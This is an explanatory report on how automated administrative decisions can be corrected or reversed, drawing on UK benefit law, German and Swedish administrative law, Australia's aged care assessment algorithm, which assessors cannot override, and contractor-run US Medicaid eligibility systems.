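# Reversing automated government decisions when officials cannot change the model

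## How official decisions are normally changed or withdrawn

An administrative decision is one that a public body makes, under legal powers, about a particular person or firm, such as whether someone receives a disability benefit, a visa, a licence or a government job. Governments have long used computers for parts of this work. In some programmes the software only gathers the documents. In others it produces a result that an official approves, and in some no official looks at the individual case. A model is the set of rules or learned parameters that turns information about a case into a result.

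Public bodies often make wrong decisions, and public law has established ways to correct them. An official can reconsider the case, a tribunal can rehear it, or a court can set the decision aside. These procedures were developed for human decision-makers and depend on someone being able to reach a different decision. That may not be possible when the decision is automated. The law may forbid staff to depart from the result, as with Australia's aged care assessment tool. A contractor may control the software, the model may be secret, or officials may be unable to correct one error without affecting many other cases.

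### Rule-based systems, learned models and hosted models

A rule-based system is software that follows conditions written by people, such as "reduce the award by 50 pence for each pound earned". If a condition is wrong, a programmer with access to the code can find it and rewrite it. A learned model gets its parameters from training on data. Nobody wrote the condition that produced a given result, so there may be no line of code to correct. A hosted model, which may be rule-based or learned, runs on computers controlled by its vendor (the company that builds, licenses or operates the system), and the agency uses it over a network.

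Officials can end up not understanding how any of these systems works. *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers by the British Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025), distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy to protect intellectual property, most people's inability to read code, and complexity that even experts cannot follow. Only the third requires a complicated system, so a benefits office can be just as unable to examine a short list of rules if a vendor keeps it secret.

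Simple software also causes many of the problems. Paul Miller wrote *A New ‘Machinery of Government’* as Ombudsman of New South Wales, the official who investigates complaints against that Australian state's agencies. He expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful automated conduct in government. Only some aspects of the technologies in the Ombudsman's case studies would count as AI.

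### One claim from application to payment

Joan Pryce, an invented claimant, works in a call centre and applies for a means-tested benefit under rules like Britain's. A rule-based system calculates the award. At the application stage, an official can ask for a missing payslip or query an answer on the form.

Next, a clerk enters Pryce's gross earnings, although the law counts pay after tax and national insurance. Anyone with access to the record can correct this quickly. If nobody does, the system calculates an award £90 a month too low. At this stage the result appears only on a screen, and an official who notices the mistake could set it aside. Setting aside a model's result in a particular case is called an override, and it is possible only if both the law and the software allow it.

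The number then has to become a legal decision. Staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) use a manual whose opening chapter, *ADM A1*, distinguishes findings made along the way from the "outcome decision". The amount Pryce earns is a finding, while the outcome decision is that Pryce is entitled to a certain amount from a certain date. Generally only the outcome decision carries a right of appeal, so Pryce can dispute the earnings only as a reason why the award is wrong. Similarly, a person whom a model has misjudged at an intermediate step must usually wait for the resulting outcome decision before appealing.

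Under the *Social Security Act 1998*, a computer may make a minister's decision about British benefits without an official looking at the case, if one of the minister's officers is responsible for operating the computer. Where the law lets a service provider make the decision, a computer for which that provider is responsible may make it too. Without such a clause, the legal position is uncertain. Sales warned that a minister's power to act through officials does not automatically extend to a machine, and Miller noted that a court may not recognise a machine's output as a decision. An official who discovers that a letter is wrong may then not know whether there is a decision to change.

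According to DWP, a decision is valid once an official has properly recorded it, but it is not fully effective until the department notifies the claimant. Notification also starts the time limits for a challenge, and payment follows. An official can suspend payments while checking a case, but correcting a decision after payment takes two steps. An official makes a new decision about entitlement, and the department pays any shortfall or recovers any overpayment.

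### Who may change the decision

Pryce starts with the office that made the decision. Under *ADM A3*, the revision chapter of DWP's manual, a claimant normally has one month from notification to ask for the decision to be reconsidered, and in most cases must do so before appealing. The original official may reconsider the case, but DWP expects a different official to do it where possible. Within that month, officials can revise the decision on any ground. They can accept a request up to twelve months late if special circumstances explain the delay.

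After that, officials can revise a decision on fewer grounds. They can do so at any time for "official error", which means a clear mistake by someone working for DWP, the tax authority or a firm providing services to the minister, to which nobody outside contributed. The clerk's wrong entry may well qualify if Pryce did not help to cause it. But the definition refers to mistakes by people, so if the fault lay in the software, Pryce would presumably have to trace it to someone who built, configured or ran the system. A separate power lets officials correct accidental errors, but only where the intended decision is clear and the slip obviously happened in recording it. That hardly fits a wrong rule in a program, because the record then shows exactly what the program calculated.

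A superior can intervene where the law gives the power to an office rather than a named individual. British benefit officials all act for the minister and must follow approved guidance. In Germany, the authority with jurisdiction over the matter has the power to withdraw a decision that is no longer open to appeal, even if another authority issued it.

If the office refuses, Pryce can appeal to a tribunal. This is merits review, in which a tribunal or official may make the decision again. The tribunal can find that the earnings figure was wrong and substitute the correct award. DWP instructs its staff to ask the tribunal to do this when they think a decision under appeal is incorrect but have not revised it themselves. Staff cannot revise the tribunal's decision afterwards, although they can replace it with a new one on limited grounds.

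Judicial review is narrower, because the court tests only whether the decision was lawful: whether the procedure was fair, the decision-maker stayed within their powers, and the outcome fell within the range of reasonable responses. If the claimant wins, the court usually quashes the decision and the public body decides again. In England the claimant must apply promptly, and within three months at the latest, though the court can extend the deadline. Sales thinks judges should be more willing to extend it in cases about automated systems, because outsiders will struggle to collect evidence about an opaque system that quickly.

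A tribunal can work from Pryce's payslips without examining the software, but a court looking for a legal fault in how the decision was made may need to know what the software did. Yet judicial review ordinarily proceeds without oral evidence or an order to disclose documents.

### Why a minister often cannot order a different result

In principle, a British minister can intervene in a benefit decision because it legally belongs to the Secretary of State, but the minister has to apply the same law as the officials. Officials make these decisions under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 judgment in which the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers cannot personally make every decision for which they answer to Parliament. If the statute entitles Pryce to £400 a month, a minister has no legal basis for ordering a payment of £300 or £500. Section 17 of the *Social Security Act 1998*,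 headed "Finality of decisions", also makes decisions final except through the routes the law provides, such as revision and appeal. This rule can leave a mistake in place, but it also protects claimants from officials who simply change their minds.

In other programmes the legislature has given the power to someone else, such as an agency head or a specialist officer. If a minister tells that person what to decide, the decision may be unlawful, because the person named in the law has not really made it. Common-law lawyers call this the rule against dictation. Ministers can still issue a ministerial directive, which instructs officials on how to use their powers. The directive must stay within the statute, and where the power is discretionary it must leave room for unusual cases. Officials must "keep their minds open for the exceptional case", a phrase Miller takes from the case law.

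The same principle limits how officials may use a model. Sales suggested that using one can be lawful where a person exercises meaningful oversight, considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the outcome. A directive to accept every result would undermine that oversight, and a directive to reject every result of a certain kind might be unlawful for the same reason.

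Sweden goes much further. Under chapter 12 of *The Instrument of Government* (2024), part of the Swedish constitution, no public authority, including parliament, may determine how an administrative authority decides a particular case that involves exercising public power over an individual or applying the law. The government sets agencies' budgets and goals and appoints their heads, but if it believes an agency has misapplied a law, it can only try to change the law, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Public agencies and how they are governed*. Wenander's *Administrative Constitutional Review in Sweden* explains that most other European systems do not separate all state agencies from the ministries in this way.

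A decision can also be hard to withdraw because people have already relied on it. Under section 48 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may withdraw an unlawful decision that burdens a person even after the time for appeal has passed, for the past as well as the future. An unlawful decision that benefits a person is harder to undo. If a model wrongly awards a bakery a €20,000 grant and the bakery spends it on an oven, the authority generally cannot withdraw the grant, because the bakery's reliance deserves protection. The bakery loses that protection if it obtained the money by deceit, supplied substantially wrong information, or knew the grant was unlawful or missed this through gross negligence. Even then, the authority has only one year from learning the relevant facts to withdraw the grant, except in cases of deceit, threats or bribery. For benefits other than money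 or its equivalent, such as a permit, the authority may withdraw the decision but must, on application, compensate the holder for losses from justified reliance.

Section 49 covers lawful decisions that the authority no longer wants. The authority can generally revoke a burdensome decision for the future, unless it would have to issue the same decision again. It can revoke a beneficial decision only on listed grounds, such as a breached condition, a change of facts that makes revocation necessary in the public interest, or serious harm to the common good. British benefit law protects claimants less when officials revisit a decision. According to DWP, officials can revise an award at any time if a mistake about a material fact made it too generous.

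These limits matter constitutionally because ministers answer for the results. DWP's accounting officer, the civil servant responsible for its spending, says ministers have a duty to account to Parliament for the department's "policies, decisions and actions". The Carltona principle, under which officials act for the minister, fits that duty as long as those officials can look at a case again. If the law binds them to a model's result, or only a vendor can alter the system, a minister may have to defend in Parliament a decision that no one in the ministry can change. Sweden's constitution keeps ministers out of individual cases so that the agency can decide them. This suggests that the problem arises when the agency also cannot decide differently, rather than whenever the minister lacks that power.

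### Five meanings of reversal

People who want an automated decision reversed may be asking for quite different things. Suppose now that Pryce's clerk made no mistake and the software itself uses gross earnings for every claimant.

| What changes | In Pryce's case | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | An official recalculates Pryce's award from net earnings | Other people's awards and the faulty rule |
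| A class of decisions (bulk reversal) | The department remakes every award based on gross earnings | The rule, which will also spoil new claims |
| The model | A programmer corrects the rule | Decisions already made |
| The use of the system | Officials calculate awards by hand or with other software | Decisions already made |
| The consequences for people | The department pays arrears and covers the charges on Pryce's overdue rent | The faulty rule and, if the payment is only compensation, the decision itself |

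An authority can do any of these without the others, and the person who can do one often cannot do another. A tribunal that corrects Pryce's award does not rewrite the department's software. A vendor can fix the software, but it can remake a legal decision only if the law gives it that function. Some statutes also give an official a substitution power, which lets the official replace a computer's decision with a new one but does not change the model.

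Courts face the same separation when a single claim exposes a fault affecting thousands of cases. English judges have declared that the law must prevail even if chaos results, but Sales found it difficult to identify a case in which a court granted relief while expecting chaos, and pointed to several in which courts treated harm to the public as a reason to refuse it. Sales suggested that courts may need orders that do justice between the parties but let a government keep using an expensive and generally effective AI system while it repairs the fault.

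It is usually physically possible to change an automated decision that officials call irreversible, but nobody has the legal power to do so, or the correction would cost more than the government will pay or come too late. Even a simple fault can be expensive to correct. Miller expects repairs to be slower and more expensive when they require rewriting a lot of code, especially if an outside vendor is involved. A claimant who learns only after two years that the software used the wrong earnings figure has missed the ordinary period for revision and must find a ground with no time limit. Delay can also cause harm that a later correction does not undo. Arrears can repay Pryce's missing £90 a month, but they will not recover a flat lost because the rent went unpaid.

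## Rules that forbid staff to depart from the result

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians who need help to keep living at home have applied to a programme called Support at Home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm calculates a funding level from them. Assessors may not change the level, even if they think it is wrong. The obstacle is the law, together with the health department's instructions about what the law allows. It is not technical, since the software came with an override function and the department says it will regularly review and update the algorithm.

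The tool grew out of a royal commission on aged care, which recommended in February 2021 that the government set up a new aged care programme and replace two assessment services with a single process. According to *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by Australia's national audit office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. The government had awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out the assessments.

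### From the interview to a funding level

Margaret Doyle, an invented applicant, is 84, has fallen twice this year and can no longer cook safely. An assessor visits her at home and asks what she can do unaided, what help she already gets and what else complicates her care. Depending on her answers, the assessor may also use one or more of 11 standard, clinically validated tests and questionnaires, which cover areas such as mobility, memory, depression and incontinence. The assessor needs clinical judgement at this stage because the algorithm uses only what the assessor records.

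The classification algorithm then processes the answers in three layers, according to emails and guidance that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The first layer covers Doyle's functional abilities, such as whether she can wash and dress. The second covers how well her present help meets her needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make her care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The algorithm can classify her as ineligible for ongoing support, eligible for a more basic scheme called the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or eligible for one of the eight ongoing levels of Support at Home.

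A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long Doyle will wait for the money. The wait can matter as much as the level. The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade publication, reported that on 31 March 2026, 100,191 people were eligible for Support at Home but still waiting for a package at their approved level, and another 98,606 were waiting for an assessment. Finally, a delegate (an official authorised to decide on behalf of the person whom the law names) makes the legal decision and Doyle receives a notice.

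The algorithm is only partly "rules-based", as the audit office describes it. In an email of 19 October 2025, a departmental official explained that the third layer consists of regression equations. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a weight estimated from past cases and adds up the results, so this layer is a small learned model attached to a rule-based system. It is far simpler than the models behind chatbots, and anyone with the equations could repeat the calculation. The official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model".

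### How the law binds the delegate

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, the delegate makes two decisions about Doyle, approving access to funded services under section 65 and setting the classification level under section 78. According to the department's emails, section 78 requires the delegate to decide the level in accordance with "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". Those criteria are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The department told assessment organisations that the criteria are prescriptive and do not allow staff to recommend or approve an ongoing level other than the one the tool gives.

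Some parliamentarians doubted this reading. In *Senate Speech* (2026), the opposition senator Paul Scarr pointed out that a user guide for assessors bars overrides and cites rule 81-10, but the rule does not mention them. Scarr, who sits on the committee that examined the Rules, said nobody had suggested to it that such guidance would follow. The omission probably does not help assessors much, because a delegate needs a legal power to depart from the criteria. If the criteria place Doyle at level 4, the delegate cannot approve level 5 merely because the rule does not prohibit overrides. The Commonwealth (federal) Ombudsman later also concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

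According to the official's email, the Rules set out the first two layers but not the third, the regression equations. If compounding factors made the difference between level 4 and level 5 for Doyle, it is less clear why a duty to follow the prescribed criteria would oblige a delegate to accept the equation's output, unless the Rules adopt the equation in some other way. The official noted that the funding algorithm for residential care follows the same approach.

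The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, could not help Doyle by telling the delegate to approve a higher level, because the delegate would then be breaking the same rules. A minister could help future applicants by amending the Aged Care Rules to loosen the criteria for level 5. The Rules are delegated legislation, so this would not require a new Act, although either house of Parliament could disallow the change. The Act's reference to "methods or procedures" might even allow a rule letting a second clinician depart from the algorithm, though the Ombudsman and the Senate both wanted Parliament to legislate for such a power. New rules would ordinarily apply only to new decisions, so Doyle would need a new assessment to benefit.

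### The overrides that survived

Officials settled these rules just before the Act took effect on 1 November 2025. A senior official circulated "dot points on override" on 14 October, and colleagues were still exchanging comments on a list of scenarios on 20 October. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing blacked out the legal advice in these emails before releasing them. Version 8.1 of the assessment manual, which contained the new limits, went out on 31 October.

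| What the assessor wants to recommend | Override allowed from 1 November 2025? |
|---|---|
| A different ongoing level, such as level 4 instead of level 3 | No |
| Ongoing home support that the tool has refused | No |
| Short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care | Yes |
| Residential care, permanent or respite | Yes, if the assessor is not also recommending ongoing home support |

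The remaining overrides let an assessor direct Doyle to a different type of care, such as a nursing home, but not give her more help at home. The department made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants, and instead advised assessors to use culturally appropriate instruments within the tool.

The messages to staff said that the manual "clarified" when overrides were possible. But the department also prepared a reply to complaints that it was removing assessors' ability to exercise clinical judgement, which suggests officials expected staff to see a real loss of discretion. According to the Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, it emerged at a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials, that the government had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the function.

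The override function remained in the software because assessors needed it for the permitted cases. According to the department's guidance, an assessor who overrides a classification is prompted for a reason. To catch forbidden uses, officials planned to monitor overrides and raise them with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. An assessor at the launch might therefore have been able to enter a different level for Doyle, but on the department's reading no delegate could lawfully have approved it.

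### What the 2023 trial tested

When assessors asked how anyone knew the algorithm was right, the department's prepared answer was that it was based on more than 22,000 assessments. These 22,002 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and was mainly meant to collect data for refining the classification system. The department then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose.

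Taylor Fry's review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released, did not analyse the models built from the data. The consultants mainly considered a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding, and they thought it prudent to run any such system that way for a period before relying on it. They said an important limitation on their opinion was that a human might still make the final funding decision. Their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human. At the time, they understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to decide how much responsibility a human should keep.

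The consultants also found that assessors used two incontinence scales and the Geriatric Depression Scale in fewer than 3% of assessments each, or with fewer than about 660 people per scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for these scales. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This did not necessarily damage the final algorithm, but it left less evidence about how some conditions add to the help a person needs.

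The Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at Senate estimates, the government never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. The department did collect 22,002 assessments in a trial, but it gathered them to build an algorithm, not to check the levels the finished algorithm set. The department has since said that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. On this evidence, nobody tested the current algorithm in its current role, setting levels that no clinician can change.

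### Consistency and clinical judgement

The government has a reasonable case for limiting discretion. Two assessors can reach different conclusions about people with the same needs, and if they have discretion, the more generous assessor's clients get more money. The department says a common algorithm gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same funding. It also says that aged care funding is limited and that standardisation allocates it fairly. If the total is fixed, a higher level for one applicant can mean a longer wait for another who has no assessor arguing for them.

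After the independent MP Monique Ryan asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care", Aged Care Minister Rae told Parliament on 9 February 2026 that the tool relies on assessors' input and gives consistency (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The department went further and attributed wrong results to what assessors had entered. Ryan replied that the department had missed the point (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*).

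A result can be wrong because an answer on the form is wrong, such as when an assessor mistakenly records that Doyle can cook. Correcting the answer then fixes the level, and the department's explanation is fair. But the level may still be too low when the answers are accurate, because the algorithm gives too little weight to a need or doesn't include it. Assessors want an override for these cases. The department's consistency argument doesn't address them, because applying the algorithm consistently repeats the same error.

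Families and clinicians say such results are common. The Medical Republic, a news site for doctors, wrote that people had been assessed at a lower level of support than they were already getting. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) described people in their nineties who learned that they could wait a year for care, and a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait. Critics chose these individual cases, which show how serious an error in the priority category can be but not how many people are affected.

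*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (MND Australia, 2026) reported that people with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body, were at every package level. Needs grow as the disease advances, so this spread alone does not prove that the algorithm is wrong. The government nevertheless made special arrangements for these patients, which the shadow health minister, Anne Ruston, took as an admission that the tool does not work. It is safer to conclude only that the government accepted that at least one diagnosis needed to be handled separately, and that it could do this for a whole class of people although delegates could not do it for an individual.

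Experts writing for the trade magazine Aged Care Insite argued that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. The errors don't have to compound, because assessors seldom need every instrument and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. The critics' stronger objection is that although researchers may have validated each instrument as a measure of, say, mobility, there are no studies of how well the integrated assessment predicts the services people use and how they fare. The critics also suspect that the algorithm sets funding systematically lower than experts would. Experienced assessors could test both that suspicion and the government's claim that humans are inconsistent by choosing levels for a large sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's results.

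### Corrections and reviews in 2026

Doyle can ask for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision notice. If someone finds an error in the assessment, the delegate has 42 days from the original decision to request a correction. Both periods are short for someone who may be ill and may not know why the algorithm put her at a particular level.

The Aged Care Guide gives early results for review requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed about 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have been misjudged. It also doesn't show that reviewers can disregard the algorithm. They presumably have to apply the same criteria as the original delegate, in which case most of the changes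 would reflect corrected or new information about the applicant.

By April, public bodies and advocacy groups had received hundreds of complaints, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman was examining the complaints, not the algorithm. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners called for human oversight and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

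The government responded in June with limited changes. It began a rapid review with little publicity, according to SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026). The review covered how the tool sets priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE confirmed that it did not cover human oversight. To make assessments easier to correct, the department also let staff edit answers afterwards and let a manager choose between two assessments of the same person, but HelloCare pointed out that nobody could override the result. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* said that the editing function created inefficiencies and left deeper questions about the tool unaddressed.

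Editing is a proper remedy for a wrong answer, but it also gives assessors an incentive to change answers that were right. An assessor who is sure that Doyle needs level 5 cannot say so directly, and can only look for answers that would produce level 5. If the original answers were accurate, changing them makes the record less truthful for the sake of a fairer result. If assessors could instead override the result with written reasons, the answers would stay intact and the department could see where clinicians disagree with its algorithm.

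### The Senate bill and the Ombudsman's report

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, against the government's opposition. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) names the Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock as the bill's sponsors. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understates a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparency in decision notices and allow backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. Backdated reassessment matters to people such as Doyle, who would not be helped by a change that applied only to future cases.

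The override reportedly applies only to people whose needs the tool has understated. This fits the complaints, but it does not address the government's worry about money, because overrides could then only raise spending or lengthen the queue. The industry body Ageing Australia supported the change and said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes.

Shortly before the vote, Rae promised human intervention in contested cases, which the government would design over the winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it, Egan reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The government first described a plan covering "outlier" results, while sector leaders wanted professional judgement in every assessment. In late October, assessors still had no power to override the algorithm's results.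 A bill would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. Twenty days later, the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman was concerned that assessors could not change results even when they judged them clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations on automated decisions from the royal commission into the earlier Robodebt welfare-debt scheme.

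The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", a year after a department official had written that it was not one. They were probably describing different problems. The equations are simple enough for an expert to follow, so the official was right about their complexity, but people outside the department could not see them. The Ombudsman welcomed the October publication but could not yet tell whether it gave independent experts enough information to recalculate an applicant's result. Whether they can do so is a good test of whether the secrecy has ended. If Doyle's daughter could enter her mother's answers and get the same level, she could also find out which answer made the difference.

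The Ombudsman's finding of unreasonable administration concerns how the department runs and explains the system. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong result. The finding would therefore hold even if the algorithm were usually right, and it does not show how many past decisions need review.

The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute a decision when the outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Independent reviewers will also examine how the tool sets levels and priorities, and the government plans to publish their report in the first half of 2027.

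Much will depend on what counts as exceptional. Someone with a rare combination of illnesses might qualify. But if the algorithm gives too little weight to a common problem such as incontinence, thousands of people could get wrong results, and none of their circumstances would be exceptional. The Ombudsman's wording would cover them, because it applies whenever the result doesn't suit the person, however common the problem is.

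In November, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports the committee's finding that flawed scoring causes severe delays, raises costs and pushes people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, added that an override would not fix the cause of the misclassification, so the next applicant would still need an assessor confident enough to use it.

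Many of the usual technical excuses for denying staff an override do not apply in Australia. The department developed the tool, although it has not said who designed the classification logic, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The department can update the algorithm, its own officials consider the model open to expert scrutiny, and an assessor already meets every applicant. Restoring the override would need little or no new software. Parliament or the minister would have to decide that a clinician's view can prevail over the prescribed result, and accept that similar people will sometimes receive different amounts.

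### The disability scheme's assessment reforms

Critics often compare the IAT with Robodebt. Healthed, a site for health professionals, considers the comparison imperfect because Robodebt sent debt notices with no human involvement in individual cases. It sees a closer parallel in planned changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities. There too, the government appears to be moving towards scoring tools that convert a person's disability into numbers, with weightings it has not made public.

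A person's chance of changing a budget calculated in this way depends on which step a reviewer may redo. A power to order a new assessment helps someone whose assessor wrongly recorded that they can shower alone. But if the recorded answers were accurate, putting them through the same formula again will produce the same budget, so the person needs a reviewer who can change the amount itself.

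## Systems that only the contractor can change

In Australia, the health department can update its aged care algorithm, but the law stops its staff from overriding a result. Many American states have nearly the opposite problem with Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The law requires states to cover people who qualify, and staff can correct a wrong refusal. But the software can keep producing the same wrong refusal until a contractor changes it, which may take months or years.

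The states run Medicaid jointly with the federal government, and it covers about 67 million people. Each state has a rule-based eligibility system that compares facts about an applicant, such as income, pregnancy and disability, with the programme's rules. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems*, a June 2024 investigation by the health policy newsroom KFF Health News, describes how state officials and contractors translate policy choices into computer code.

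### State-owned systems that contractors run

A handful of states run their own eligibility systems, and the rest rely on contractors. The consulting firm Deloitte is by far the largest. By September 2024, 25 states had awarded it contracts worth at least $6 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's work for human services agencies, said "They're not Deloitte systems" because the states own the technology, direct its operation and decide the policies.

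Smith is right about ownership, and the courts hold the states responsible. People who lost coverage in Tennessee sued the state, not Deloitte, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had broken the law. But to change a system, its owner needs programmers who know how the rules and data connections fit together, and most of them work for the contractor. Matt Salo, a former head of the association of state Medicaid directors, told KFF Health News that the companies hold the expertise and are "running circles around the state capacity".

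Contractors received 82% of the $9.0 billion that the states and the federal government spent on Medicaid computer systems in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *State Medicaid Enterprise Systems* (2026), a brief from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. That total includes systems that pay doctors and hospitals as well as those that decide eligibility. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing approved systems and 75% of the cost of running them, so a state pays only a small part of the cost of most changes. However, a state has to apply for extra federal money, and federal officials have 60 days to answer. The 60 days start again if they ask for more information.

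### How one repair took ten months

A state usually alters its system by submitting a change request, a formal and usually priced order to the vendor. Beverly Likens of Kentucky lost her Medicaid coverage in June 2023, partly because a fault in the state's Deloitte-run system blocked her new online application. She quickly got her coverage back with a lawyer's help. In September, state officials told a legal aid group that they had submitted a change order to fix the fault.

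Several areas of Kentucky's health cabinet had to vet, negotiate and approve the request. The state launched the first phase in April 2024, ten months after Likens lost her coverage, and a second in July. The work cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours, or a little under $150 an hour.

A state spokesperson said the request addressed a "limitation of the system rather than technical issues". That distinction can determine who pays. Deloitte says it repairs defects without billing for extra hours, and that change requests are for other things, such as new policies. "We don't get a change request to fix an issue," said Karen Walsh, a Deloitte spokesperson.

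The distinction seems to depend on what the state ordered. Suppose the software does not accept online applications from people whose coverage has just ended. If the state asked for software that accepts them and the programmers wrote that condition wrongly, the contractor has made a mistake and should correct it for free. If nobody thought of such applicants when the state and the contractor wrote the specification, the software does what the state ordered, and the state must buy an addition. Likens could not have applied online in either case.

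### Florida's dispute over what counts as a defect

In 2022, federal regulators approved Florida's plan to extend Medicaid coverage after childbirth from two months to twelve. In April 2023, state officials discovered that the system had gone back to giving mothers two months, according to William Roberts, a state employee who reviews eligibility decisions. He said this in 2024 testimony in a class action against the state over how it ended people's coverage.

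Harikumar Kallumkal, the Deloitte managing director in charge of Florida's system, first testified that the system had been providing the full twelve months of coverage. Kallumkal then said that the problem was not a defect, but that Deloitte had fixed it anyway at no charge. Kallumkal added that a separate defect might have caused mothers to lose coverage, because the system was failing to load some older data needed to work out their entitlement. Kallumkal did not know how many cases this had affected.

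Chang and Liss (2024), in *Florida moms abruptly lost postpartum health coverage*, reported that, according to Kallumkal, Deloitte had fixed the problem by April or May 2024. That was about a year after officials discovered it. So even when a state pays nothing for a repair, it may have to wait a long time and may not get a clear account of what went wrong.

Colorado tried to make Deloitte bear more of the cost of fixing the state's system. In 2020, auditors found errors in 67% of the notices they sampled, and the state's top Medicaid official told legislators she could not ask them for money to fix a system the state had already paid tens of millions for. In the negotiations that followed, Deloitte credited the state $5 million towards additional work. But in 2023, auditors found problems in 90% of the notices they sampled. Jamie Perkins, who worked on making the notices clearer until 2021,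 told KFF Health News that the state was paying Deloitte to fix problems Deloitte had caused. Colorado says its contract now sets out what happens when the contractor causes a problem, and that it had rewritten most of the notices by mid-2024.

### Estimates and annual caps

Once a state and its contractor agree that something is a change, the contractor estimates the hours it will take. Contracts usually include money for changes but cap the hours or the number of updates each year, so officials have to choose which faults to fix first.

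The Florida plaintiffs also complained that the state's termination notices did not explain why people were losing coverage. In October 2023, soon after they sued, the state asked Deloitte what it would take to change the notices. Deloitte estimated about 28,000 hours. Florida set aside only 12,600 hours a year for all revisions, so it would have had to amend the contract and pay more. Deloitte later offered a narrower version that would take 12,000 hours, leaving only 600 hours of a year's allowance for every other change.

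Kallumkal acknowledged under cross-examination that extra hours mean more revenue for Deloitte. This does not show the estimate was too high, but a state without its own experts on the code has trouble checking such an estimate and cannot easily ask another firm to do the job for less.

The totals in other states are much larger. Deloitte estimated that 35 change requests in Georgia in 2023 would take more than 104,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work for one person. In Tennessee, the most Deloitte could earn from changes outside the original contract rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years, under an amendment signed in 2023.

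Georgia said it had made changes to follow new federal and state policies and to meet its business needs. Tennessee said that the higher ceiling covered modernisation and new federal requirements related to the pandemic, and that it does not pay to fix vendors' errors. These sums are not the price of correcting errors, but a fault that needs a change request competes with this other work for the same hours. In Texas, the waiting list for changes was years long.

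Smith responded that Deloitte makes some changes in a day and others in a month, and that "we're often not necessarily the constraint". That is plausible, since Kentucky's request had to pass through several parts of the state government. A state may also have to wait for federal approval or find its share of the money. Some changes are hard for any programmer because, according to MACPAC, changing one Medicaid system often means changing others that exchange data with it.

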